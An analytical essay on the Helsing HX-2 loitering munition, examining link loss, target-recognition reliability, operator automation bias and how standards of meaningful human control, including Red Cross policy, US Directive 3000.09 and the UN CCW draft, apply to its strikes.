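Köhler told journalists that the aircraft needs little further work and that Helsing would concentrate on the software. The first plan UAS Vision reports is for the drone to identify where a target is most vulnerable and adjust its approach angle accordingly. In Case A, the operator would still have chosen the tank, but the software would determine the drone's approach. An operator might confirm a target while the drone is approaching over open ground, and the software might then redirect it over an occupied farmhouse, which it could hit if it fell short.

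Köhler also said that if a vehicle's crew notices the drone and hides behind smoke, the HX-2 currently continues its approach but cannot follow the vehicle's movements and will miss. He suggested that in future it might recognise the smoke and either change its angle or attack again once the air has cleared.

On a second approach, the drone would be relying on an older confirmation from the operator. If the smoke lasts a minute, a vehicle moving at 30 kilometres an hour can travel 500 metres, and another vehicle can take its place. When it returns, the drone has to re-identify the target before it can attack. With a working link, the operator could look at the new picture and confirm the target again. Without a link, either the drone abandons the attack or its software decides that the vehicle now in view is the one from a minute earlier. The flight began as Case A, but this decision is much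 closer to Case B. In the published account, Köhler did not say whether a second attack would need a second approval.

A drone that can abandon an approach because of smoke could also, at least in principle, protect people by abandoning one when a bus pulls up beside the tank. It would need software that recognises the bus and a rule that puts sparing the bus ahead of hitting the tank. Köhler presented the feature only as a way to hit more targets. There is currently no public evidence that the HX-2 can break off a dive by itself.

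### One operator and several drones

The HX-2 can also fly in groups. At the 2024 launch, Helsing described swarms "controlled by single human operators", and Gundbert Scherf later said its partnership with the Danish software company Systematic aimed for "less operators and more drones", as Rozouvan reports. Altra makes a plan for the swarm, and teams in the field prepare and launch the aircraft. The onboard software processes sensor data in flight and sends a picture of the situation up the chain of command. Altra also recommends targets, according to Barone, though Helsing says that operators keep the authority to engage them.

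An operator with several drones has to check their targets one at a time. At the Eurosatory arms fair in 2026, Rheinmetall showed an armoured truck with a launcher for six HX-2s, Portal Obronny reports. If all six find their targets at the same moment and the operator takes 20 seconds to check each one, the sixth drone waits 100 seconds before the operator looks at its video. A minute of contact would be ample for one drone. But if jamming cuts all six links after a minute, the operator has approved three attacks and can no longer stop them, and the other three drones are in Case B.

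The operator could clear the queue by checking faster, but would see less. Helsing could let the software confirm, which would remove the human decision. Helsing could also stagger the arrivals or add operators, although adding operators works against Scherf's stated aim.

It is also unclear how the drones divide up targets when they lose contact with the ground. If two of them have similar target descriptions and cannot communicate, both may choose the same vehicle. Because the HX-2 cannot tell that a target is already destroyed, the second drone might attack a wreck. Requiring the operator to confirm each drone's attack would reduce this risk if the operator still has a link to the second drone after the first has hit.

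### What the HX-2 LT changes

In October 2026, Rozouvan reported growing Ukrainian demand for a variant called the HX-2 LT. Public sources do not make clear what "LT" stands for or how the variant differs from the standard drone. An unnamed industry source said that the HX-2 is "Starlink-free and therefore the end-user has complete control".

That remark has a political as well as a technical background. The Standard's *Can Europe step in as Ukraine struggles with Starlink* (2026) reports that Starshield, the military version of Starlink, stopped working on fast-moving Ukrainian terminals that month. Elon Musk wrote that the US military, and ultimately the president, decides on any speed limits. Bohdan Sas, co-founder of the Ukrainian drone company Buntar Aerospace, concluded that nobody can rely solely on something "that can be switched off".

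For a Ukrainian unit, "complete control" mainly means that an American company or government cannot cut the connection. This improves human control, because a link that works at the drone's full speed lets the operator confirm later and watch for longer. But a radio cannot provide complete control. The horizon still limits any direct link, whoever owns the network, and 24tv.ua notes that the characteristics of the HX-2's own channel remain undisclosed.

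## How dependable are the drone's target recognition and the operator's check?

A better link gives the operator more time to catch a mistake, but the operator still has to notice it. The protection provided by the operator's confirmation depends on how often the software proposes the wrong object and how often the operator accepts a wrong proposal. Neither rate is public for the HX-2. Published hit rates range from 36 percent to nearly 100 percent, and both sides use them as evidence about the drone's AI.

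### Results from Ukraine

The Defense Post's *Ukraine, Germany Pause Further Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Technical Issues* reports that, according to the internal German presentation of 20 November 2025, some HX-2s lacked the AI components for terminal guidance, midcourse navigation and visual target acquisition. An HX-2 without terminal guidance can't finish an attack by itself after losing the link, so it couldn't carry out Case A. Without visual target acquisition, the software can't propose a target for the operator to check.

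If Bloomberg's sources are right, pilots would have had to do the recognition software's work themselves, over a video link that jamming was cutting. Poor results with incomplete drones reflect badly on what Helsing had delivered by then, but they are weak evidence of how well the software works once it is installed.

The lowest hit rate comes from a Ukrainian document that reached the German defence ministry and then the newspaper *Die Welt*. According to Militarnyi's *WELT*, which relays the story, the HX-2 hit its target in 5 of 14 cases, or 36 percent. The main causes were unstable video, limited target acquisition and awkward touch controls, which pushed operators into risky manoeuvres. Russian air defences were not a main cause. Geekweek Interia's *Niemieckie drony HX-2 są do bani* specifies that the *automatic* detection of targets was limited.

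Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine* reports that the camera was fixed and had no zoom, so operators had to fly dangerously close to identify a target and lost drones doing it. This matters more for human control than the hit rate does. Defence officials and company representatives replied that the data came from an earlier configuration and that upgrades would improve the results. They may well be right, and fourteen flights is also a very small sample, statistically compatible with a long-run hit rate of about 16 to 61 percent.

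Later reports from the front were better, though mixed. Soldiers of the 59th Brigade put their success rate at about 80 percent and blamed the failures on catapults and lost signals, according to DraftIDF. Near Pokrovsk, a senior sergeant told DW that the older HF-1 had also started badly but hit more than half its targets after Helsing responded to feedback. The soldiers there had found several shortcomings in the HX-2 but did not want to make them public.

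The crew commander said that the HX-2 cannot tell whether a target has already been destroyed. This is the only public description by a user of a specific limit in the drone's recognition. A burnt-out tank has much the same outline as a working one, so the software can correctly label it "tank" and still propose a target that nobody should attack. This crew was also using the software to select targets, which is hard to reconcile with Fiorenza's report that Ukraine would not use automatic target recognition.

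### Helsing's reply and the tests elsewhere

A Helsing spokesperson called the presentation behind the Bloomberg story "unapproved and unverified", according to The Defense Post's *Helsing Disputes Reports Ukraine Paused HX-2 Drone Orders*. The German defence ministry partly supported this. Its spokeswoman said the ministry's leadership had not reviewed or approved the presentation, UNN's *Ukraine postpones new Helsing drone orders due to testing issues* reports. An unapproved document can still be accurate, however. Helsing specifically rejected the claim that many HX-2s failed on take-off, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (2026), but its published statement of 19 January 2026 does not mention the missing AI components.

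In that statement, Helsing claimed hit rates "very close to or of 100%" in military tests in Germany, the United Kingdom and Kenya. As evidence, it cited newspaper articles, including some in the *Financial Times* and *Handelsblatt*, rather than test reports. UAS Vision reports that Niklas Köhler declined at his briefing to comment on the German tests or the British Army's tests in Kenya.

The company has been even vaguer about Ukraine. It called the officially documented hit rate of the first flights "encouraging" without giving the number. It later told DW that too few HX-2s had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment, and at the end of April 2026 it did not answer a question about the current hit rate. The statement that too few had flown is hard to reconcile with the anonymous industry source's claim of thousands of Ukrainian missions since October 2025, unless most of those missions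 took place after the spring.

Project Flytrap, the American exercise in Lithuania, produced the best result reported with numbers. Litnarovych (2026), citing Axios, reports in *Ukraine-Proven Helsing HX-2 Drone Gets US Army Trial Run in Lithuania* that Helsing's 17 drones made 15 successful engagements (88 percent) and two near-misses, and adds that a company representative confirmed the trial was a success. Even with so small a sample, chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference from the lower rate in the Ukrainian document, because the result is compatible with long-run rates of about 66 to 97 percent. The drone had improved, the exercise was easier than the front, or, probably, both.

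Army Recognition calls the 15 successes "kills", though they took place in an exercise. Public accounts don't describe the targets, how close the near-misses came, or whether decoys and civilian vehicles stood nearby. Army Recognition warns that decoys, camouflage, false signatures and bad weather can still affect the drone. It also reports that Flytrap collected standardised data, so the US Army may know how often the software marked the wrong object.

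The German live-fire trials of November 2026 can't show how dependable the target recognition or the operator's check is, even if the procurement office eventually publishes the number of shots and hits. Höller notes that the drones had to hit *designated* targets. If someone has already designated a tank, the test doesn't show whether the software on its own would have chosen the tractor parked beside it.

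### Where does "99.9 percent" come from?

The most impressive accuracy figure for the HX-2 has no traceable source. In an article about Helsing's launch of an HX-2 from a boat near Plymouth in 2026, the Ukrainian news site LB.ua writes that visual navigation and re-identification let the drone hold an object autonomously "with an accuracy of up to 99.9%". The article attributes the news of the launch to Helsing, but gives no test, conditions or source for the percentage. Militarnyi's *Adaptation of German HX-2 Drone for Launch From Maritime Platforms* (2026) covers the same announcement without the figure, and Helsing's product page gives no accuracy figure.

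Without the conditions, the number could mean very different things. Suppose it means that the tracker keeps its target in 999 of 1,000 attacks. That would be excellent. But suppose it means 999 of 1,000 *images*, and the camera takes 30 a second (an invented rate). A 15-second dive contains 450 images, and if the errors were independent, the chance of getting through all of them without one would be

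0.999⁴⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64.

The tracker would then make at least one error in more than a third of dives. This calculation is too pessimistic because real trackers can often recover after a bad image, but it shows that "99.9 percent" means little unless the reader knows what it is a percentage of.

Even on the favourable reading, the figure is about *holding* an object and not about choosing the right one.

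### Why a hit rate does not measure wrong-target errors

Hit rates have a similar problem, because they don't show what a drone strikes when it misses. Two types of drone that each hit the intended target in eight of ten flights have the same hit rate of 80 percent, even if one type's two failures land in an empty field and the other's hit a bus and an ambulance. The more dangerous type could even look better if someone carelessly records a hit whenever a drone strikes the object it was steering towards, whether or not that was the intended target.

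A low hit rate doesn't mean the drone often attacks the wrong target. The reported failures in Ukraine involved catapults, video and lost signals, and none of the accounts mentions an HX-2 attacking the wrong object. That is mildly reassuring, but crews might not notice such an error deep behind Russian lines and would have little reason to publicize it.

To measure wrong-target errors, testers need scenes that contain tractors, ambulances, wrecks and friendly tanks, and plenty of scenes with no valid target, because a drone that detects every real tank may also report tanks that aren't there. They then record how often the software proposes an object that it shouldn't, and repeat the test in fog, at dusk and over unfamiliar terrain.

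Showing that the software rarely makes mistakes takes many trials. If it had made 17 proposals at Flytrap, all of them correct, that result would still be statistically compatible with a true error rate of up to about 16 percent. Testers would need roughly 300 correct proposals in a row to show, with the usual 95 percent confidence, that fewer than one in 100 is wrong.

Helsing could produce numbers on that scale. Köhler told journalists that the company had destroyed an average of 30 drones a week for about two years, and that a system like this needs 3,000 to 4,000 test flights for calibration, most of which Helsing replaces with simulation. A simulator can run thousands of scenes containing a bus, but the results would be reliable only if the simulated buses closely resembled real ones. UAS Vision's account focuses on hitting the target under difficult conditions. Neither Helsing nor any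 army that has tested the HX-2 is known to have published a wrong-target rate.

### Why people accept a machine's mistakes

The operator's confirmation is supposed to catch the software's mistakes. Psychologists have studied how well people catch such mistakes in cockpits, hospitals and control rooms. They use the term *automation bias* for the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without enough checking. It can lead someone to follow a wrong recommendation, or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

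Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias in a military setting in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. The people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most inclined to over-rely on it, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most.

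This pattern is worrying for an army that has to train many operators quickly. According to DraftIDF, a Ukrainian regiment trains experienced pilots and newcomers on the HX-2 within a few weeks. Such a course might teach some of them just enough to trust the system too much. But Horowitz and Kahn studied ordinary adults and their general familiarity with AI, so their result at most suggests a risk for soldiers trained on one particular weapon.

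*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, reports two experiments in which a total of more than 500 people controlled a simulated armed drone. Participants saw a rapid series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then saw one again without its mark and had to say whether it had shown an enemy or a civilian. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and the participants decided whether to fire. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their judgement in roughly three-fifths of cases in one experiment and two-thirds in the other. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, the level expected from guessing.

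The participants were not soldiers, and no lives were at stake. The task was also deliberately hard, and it is reasonable to take advice when you are unsure if you think the adviser is competent. But the participants overestimated the robot's competence. An HX-2 operator looking at a blurred shape faces the same difficulty, because they may have no independent way to check the software's proposal.

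In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested experts by having 27 radiologists rate breast scans alongside a category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
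| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the scans right when the suggestion was wrong. The radiologists saw the suggestion along with the image, much as the HX-2's operator starts with an object that the software has already marked. In this respect, the experiment is closer to confirming a target than the aircraft and drone studies, whose participants formed their own opinion before they received the machine's answer.

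Warning operators that the system can fail doesn't solve the problem by itself. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had each completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with a chatbot's help. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the chatbot's advice on three of the six cases. That group scored about 73 percent on average, against 85 percent for the group that received unaltered advice. The trial was small and tested a very different task, but it gives reason to doubt that teaching operators the system's limits, which Barone reports is one aim of Helsing's HX-2 trainer, will protect them from automation bias.

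### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-known military example is from the invasion of Iraq. On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both crew members. Patriot is an American air-defence system whose radar and software classify incoming objects and recommend which ones to shoot down. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery did not receive the identification signal that should have marked the jet as friendly.

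The British defence ministry's inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had focused more on recognising generic threats than on spotting false alarms. Some of their communications equipment had not arrived, so they lacked the wider air picture that might have revealed the mistake. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

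On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system falsely detected a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes in *Army of None* (2018) how an officer ordered the launchers made ready without intending to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once they were ready.

In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot missile system's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, argues in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that people are poor at supervising a system that nearly always works, and that the army's training had not prepared crews to doubt it.

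The comparison with the HX-2 has limits. The Patriot crew believed that a missile was coming at them, and hesitating might have killed them. An HX-2 crew in a shelter dozens of kilometres from the target loses only a drone if it refuses. The HX-2 operator also sees a picture of the target, while the Patriot crew saw symbols on a screen. But the Tornado case shows that a person can be formally in the loop, with the power to refuse and a minute to use it, and still add very little to the machine's classification. To add more, that person needs information that the machine hasn't already interpreted.

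### What can the HX-2's operator see?

For the HX-2 that information is mainly the video, and the complaint about the fixed camera suggests that early operators struggled with it. A rough calculation shows why. In *Analysis of Image Forming Systems* (1958), the US Army scientist John Johnson worked out how much detail observers need to detect, recognise or identify an object half the time. On modern screens, this is equivalent to about 2 pixels across the object to detect it, 8 to recognise it as a tank and not a truck, and 13 to identify the type of tank.

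Helsing has not published the details of the HX-2's camera, so assume one that is 1,280 pixels wide and covers an angle of 60 degrees without zoom. A tank 3.5 metres wide then fills

*p* ≈ 3,900 / *D*

pixels at a distance of *D* metres.

| Distance | Pixels across the tank | What half of observers could do | Time to impact at 220 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 4 | Detect an object | 16 s |
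| 500 m | 8 | Tell a tank from a truck | 8 s |
| 300 m | 13 | Tell one type of tank from another | 5 s |

These distances are for a clear, steady picture. Compression, haze, camouflage and an unstable link would shorten them. With this hypothetical camera, a target five kilometres away would appear less than one pixel wide, so an operator who confirmed it would in effect be relying on the software's identification.

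The operator can get a better look by having the drone circle closer, but then people on the ground can hear it and shoot at it, as the losses in the Ukrainian document suggest. A better camera would help more than almost anything else, and the later configuration may have one. A separate reconnaissance drone can also help if its picture reaches the same operator and clearly shows the same vehicle, which is not easy to ensure when there are three tanks in a wood.

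The display also affects how well the operator checks a target. If the software draws a box around an object and labels it "tank, 94%", the operator sees the software's answer before judging the image. A designer could instead show the unmarked image first, or place the original reconnaissance photograph next to the live video for comparison. Helsing lists screen design among the factors that affect the quality of a check, but it hasn't published what the confirmation screen shows or how that changes when one person handles several drones.

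### How a rare mistake gets through

An example with invented numbers shows how the machine's errors and the operator's combine. Suppose HX-2s propose 1,000 targets, and 2 percent of them, or 20, are wrong because the object is a bus, a wreck or a friendly vehicle. If the operators reject 70 percent of those 20, or 14, the drones attack the other 6 with human approval.

In general, the number of wrong attacks is

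*W* = *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*),

where *N* is the number of proposals, *e* the share that are wrong and *c* the share of wrong proposals that the operators catch.

| Invented situation | Wrong proposals in 1,000 | Share the operators catch | Wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human check | 20 | 0% | 20 |
| Careful operators | 20 | 70% | 6 |
| Hurried operators with poor video | 20 | 30% | 14 |
| Better software, but operators trust it more | 10 | 30% | 7 |

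The operator's check is worth having, since careful operators prevent 14 of 20 wrong attacks. But the last row shows that halving the software's errors can lead to more wrong attacks than before if operators check less carefully because the software is so good.

There is some reason to expect this. A crew that receives five proposals a week would see a wrong one only every ten weeks on average at the 2 percent rate, and every twenty at 1 percent. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for tools in images resembling baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did, because they got used to finding nothing.

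A value of *c* measured on easy mistakes may not hold for difficult ones. An operator will nearly always reject a red bus in good light, but the software will rarely propose one as a target. The software is more likely to go wrong on a vehicle half hidden under branches or a burnt-out hull seen from far away, which people also find difficult to identify. If the operator and the software fail on the same images, the check catches far fewer errors than its average suggests.

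Link loss makes this worse, because an operator who accepted a shape at 1,000 metres never sees the clearer image at 500 metres, which might show that the shape is a bus. In Case B, if the drone were allowed to attack, all 20 wrong proposals in the example would become attacks.

An army could measure both rates before relying on them. Airports already insert fake images of weapons into baggage scans to see whether staff notice, and instructors could do the same with wrong target proposals. Helsing's training simulator seems well suited to this, since Barone reports that it can simulate varied targets, bad weather, jamming and several drones at once, and has tools for reviewing each session. Neither Helsing nor any customer has published a count of how many wrong targets operators approve in the simulator.

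## Does a strike after link loss meet the standards of meaningful human control?

The operator's check, however careful, covers only what the operator could see at the time. Diplomats, lawyers and campaigners use the term *meaningful human control* when they discuss whether such a check still counts as control once the link has failed. The term means that people must have enough knowledge, time and power over an attack to make it their own decision and to answer for it. No weapons treaty contains the term, and people who have tried to define it disagree about how long that power must last.

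### Where the phrase came from

Article 36, a British group that campaigns against weapons harmful to civilians, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 in its comments on British policy. The government had promised that its weapons would always remain under human control. The group objected that this could mean very little, and added "meaningful" to exclude nominal control, such as that of a soldier who presses a button whenever a computer prompts him.

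In *Key Elements of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), Article 36 listed what it thought such control requires:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent
- accurate information for the user about the aim of the attack, the weapon and the place where it will strike
- timely human judgement and action, with the potential to intervene in time
- accountability for the result

An HX-2 crew could have accurate information if the video clearly shows the tank and its surroundings, and the army could ensure accountability by recording who confirmed what. Outsiders would find it hard to judge predictability without published error rates. Link loss mainly affects the demand for timely judgement and intervention, because the operator can judge the target in time and then lose any chance to intervene. Article 36 did not specify how long that chance must last, so both sides can cite its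 list.

The elements also depend on each other. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, told governments in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control, and that this control requires users to understand how a system works. For the HX-2, users would need to know what the drone does when it loses contact.

Christian Enemark, in *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, his evidence to a British parliamentary committee, adds that control should be part of a weapon's design. If someone can hand target selection to the software by flicking a switch, he argues, human control is less meaningful because people can give it away so easily. By that measure, people have firmer control over an HX-2 that is unable to attack without confirmation than over one whose settings only forbid such an attack. Simon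 Brünjes answered that an attack without confirmation was "technically" possible, which suggests that the HX-2 has the weaker form of control, at least if the function is already on the drone.

### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argue that people can control a system without operating it directly. They set out two conditions for meaningful human control, which they adapted from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility.

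They call the first condition *tracking*. The system has to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Suppose a child runs into the road and a car brakes automatically. The driver may not have seen the child, but the car did what the driver had good reason to want. If the car brakes for children but not for people in wheelchairs, it only partly tracks the driver's reasons.

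The other condition, *tracing*, requires that the system's action lead back to at least one person, among those who designed or used it, who understood what it could do and recognised their responsibility for its effects. Suppose a hospital pump gives a patient the wrong dose. If the nurse knew the pump well and set it carelessly, the mistake traces back to her. If a manager gave her an unfamiliar pump and no training, the mistake does not trace back to her, though it may trace back to the manager.

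On this account, a radio link is useful but not essential. A drone that lost contact would still track its operator's reasons if it turned away because a bus had stopped beside the tank. Even with a perfect link, a drone might fail to track those reasons if its operator was busy watching five other video feeds.

The HX-2 does less well. An operator might approve an attack because the target is a working enemy tank with nobody else nearby. As far as is publicly known, the drone responds after link loss only to the tank's location. If the tank is already burning or a bus is beside it, the operator's reasons no longer support the attack, but the drone continues it.

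The account is also incomplete, because people's reasons can conflict. A commander may want the tank destroyed almost regardless of the harm to others, while the crew has orders to spare the bus. A drone that ignores the bus still tracks the commander's reasons. Someone has to decide which reasons count, and for weapons that is largely a matter of law.

### What the Red Cross wants to prohibit

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) prefers specific rules, and since 2021 it has asked governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot adequately understand, predict and explain. It would allow other autonomous weapons with limits on the type of target, the duration, area and scale of the attack, and the presence of civilians. People would also have to supervise the weapon and be able to intervene and deactivate it in time.

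The target limit restricts these weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains why with the example of a civilian bus that has temporarily carried soldiers. By the time an autonomous weapon strikes, the bus may be carrying civilians again. A tank's use is much less likely to change in half an hour. Trucks are a harder case because armies and farmers can drive similar ones.

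The proposed ban on targeting people covers weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents a person. It would not cover an HX-2 searching for a main battle tank, even though the attack would probably kill the crew. But one of the ICRC's reasons for the ban is that such weapons may strike soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, and a tank crew may also be trying to surrender.

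These limits apply only to autonomous weapons as the ICRC defines them. In Case A, the operator has chosen the specific tank, so the definition doesn't cover the attack. In Case B, the demand for supervision is the main obstacle, because nobody can supervise or deactivate a drone that is out of contact.

### The American directive

The US Department of Defense reissued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is different from requiring that they be able to intervene at all times.

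The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon is close to the Red Cross one. A *semi-autonomous* weapon, by contrast, engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. These weapons include munitions that steer themselves to such a target after launch, even if nobody can call them back. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020) describes such munitions as delivering effects to "human-identified targets". An HX-2 in Case A fits that description.

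*US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) makes the same distinction between using autonomy to carry out an operator's intent to strike a specific target and using it to engage targets the operator did not know of when activating the weapon.

Case B is sometimes hard to classify. The directive also counts a munition that finds its target after launch as semi-autonomous, if the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that only selected targets will be in the sensor's view. If an officer selects one particular tank, parked alone in an open field, and the HX-2 starts searching only when it arrives there, the officer can fairly claim to have chosen the target, even without a later confirmation.

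The claim becomes much weaker if the tank can move. An HX-2 launched from 40 kilometres away takes about 11 minutes to arrive, even at top speed. In that time, a tank driving at 30 kilometres an hour can travel 5.5 kilometres in any direction, so it could be anywhere in a circle of more than 90 square kilometres. If the drone searches an area that large for "a main battle tank", the software is choosing from whatever tanks are there.

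The first version of the directive, from 2012, required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if they lost communications, they would not select and engage a target that an authorised operator had not already selected. That rule permits Case A and excludes a Case B strike in which the drone searches for any tank. It does not address what should happen if a bus arrives beside the selected tank.

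### The talks in Geneva

International talks on lethal autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a small minority can block a new rule. A group of government experts has been drafting elements of a possible agreement.

The 18 December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) states that "Context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of lethal autonomous weapons systems comply with international law. Under the draft, states should apply this by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and should ensure that the system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention.

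Under one measure directly relevant to link loss, states should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in a timely manner "and/or" that it has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. The "or" means that a drone that has lost contact could comply by destroying itself when its time limit expired. That would prevent it from searching indefinitely, but would not protect a bus that arrived before the deadline.

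That draft does not contain the word "meaningful". UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, listed a side event with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title. The Red Cross still uses the older phrase, including in the headline of ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November.

Experts revised the draft several times in 2026. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, writes that the June version tied the level of judgement and control to the operational context and the characteristics of the system. Delegations repeatedly complained that the concept was vague. The group adopted its final report on 4 September. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said afterwards that the report still included a requirement of control and human judgement.

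Before the text was adopted, the chair explained which weapons it covers. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he said that coverage depends on what a system *is capable of*, not its purpose or main function. He also distinguished between a particular formation that personnel have picked out and a class of targets within which the system itself determines what to attack. A weapon that makes that determination is covered even if a person defined the class.

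This could cover the HX-2 even on flights where the operator confirms every target. If the drone can also search for a tank and attack it without confirmation, it is capable of autonomous attack. The chair's explanation leaves open whether a function counts if it is installed but locked. The drone would not be illegal if the text covered it, but governments would be expected to apply the measures on human control to it.

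States also disagree about what they have agreed to. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting, records three positions. Türkiye said for the record that the references to control do not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Russia said that states should decide for themselves on the specific forms of control. Austria insisted that humans must always remain in control, and regretted that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes to the text at the last minute.

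In October 2026, the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution that the ICRC describes as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. The resolution is not binding and could not override the consensus rule in Geneva. Halfway through the convention's Review Conference there in November, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 governments in favour of binding rules. The United States and Russia opposed such rules, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

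The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate is to "develop" an instrument. The Swiss foreign ministry described it as a mandate to begin drafting, in a release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The experts have two years and are also to recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol. Anews reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

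No dedicated treaty currently specifies how long an operator must remain able to stop a strike drone, and the draft leaves governments plenty of room to reach different answers.

### The standards applied to the three cases

The table is based on public descriptions of the HX-2 and the assumption that the reported target is a tank. The last row uses the December 2025 draft and the chair's later explanation of which weapons it covers.

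| Standard | Case A: confirmed, then out of contact | Case B: out of contact before confirmation | Case C: confirmed, out of contact, scene changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 elements | Largely met if the operator had a clear view and little flight time remains, though predictability is unproven | Not met, because nobody has judged the object under attack | Not met if an operator with a link could have reacted to the change |
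| Tracking | Met while the facts behind the approval still hold | Met only if the software finds the right tank and the attack still makes sense there | Not met, because the drone does not respond to the new facts |
| Tracing | Met if the operator understood that the drone would carry on | Met at best through whoever launched it, if they understood what it might attack | Possibly met, if the operator knew that the drone could not react |
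| Red Cross policy | Outside the limits on autonomous weapons, because a person chose the target | Inside them, and not met, because nobody can supervise or deactivate the drone | As in Case A, unless the tracker has moved to an object that nobody chose |
| Directive 3000.09 | Semi-autonomous, with no need for a link after selection | Autonomous, unless procedures make it very likely that only the selected tank is in view | Still semi-autonomous; designers must make a jump to another object unlikely |
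| UN draft | Outside the draft if the drone can attack only confirmed targets | Inside it; possible with tight limits and a self-destruct mechanism, if users can anticipate the effects | As in Case A; if the drone is covered, users must have been able to anticipate and limit the effects |

Case B does worst under almost every definition. The definitions differ mainly on Case C, because the Red Cross and American ones depend on who selected the target. Under those two, the result is the same even if a bus later arrives at the target. The general law of war still applies to the attack, but these two definitions do not account for the loss of control.

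In Case C, the operator confirms a tank from five kilometres away. Under tracing, an operator who knows that the link will probably fail and that the drone cannot react to a bus is easier to hold responsible than one who does not. But that knowledge does not protect the passengers on the bus, which is a good reason to require tracking as well as tracing, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do.

### Does the power to stop have to last until impact?

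People who think control before link loss is enough can point to artillery. Nobody can call back an ordinary shell, yet few would say that the gun crew has no control over its fire. The crew controls it by choosing the target and knowing roughly what the shell will do. If strike drones had to keep a link until impact, an enemy could protect its tanks by jamming the link, and the attacking army might use artillery instead. That could be worse for people nearby, because shells often land further from the target than drones do.

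The weak premise is that the situation the operator approved will last until the drone arrives. How reasonable this is depends on the time and the place. Suppose relevant changes, such as a person walking up to the tank, occur at random and on average once every *τ* seconds. The chance of at least one such change within *t* seconds is then

*P* = 1 − e^(−*t*/*τ*).

The average intervals in this table are invented.

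| Time from the operator's last view to impact | Remote field, one change every 30 minutes | Village street, one change every 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| 15 s | 0.8% | 12% |
| 82 s | 4.5% | 50% |

If an army accepted a 1 percent chance of a relevant change, an approval would stay valid for about 18 seconds in the field and just over one second on the street. Real changes are less regular, and some would not affect the decision to attack, but the example shows why a confirmation that is good enough in one place can be nearly useless in another.

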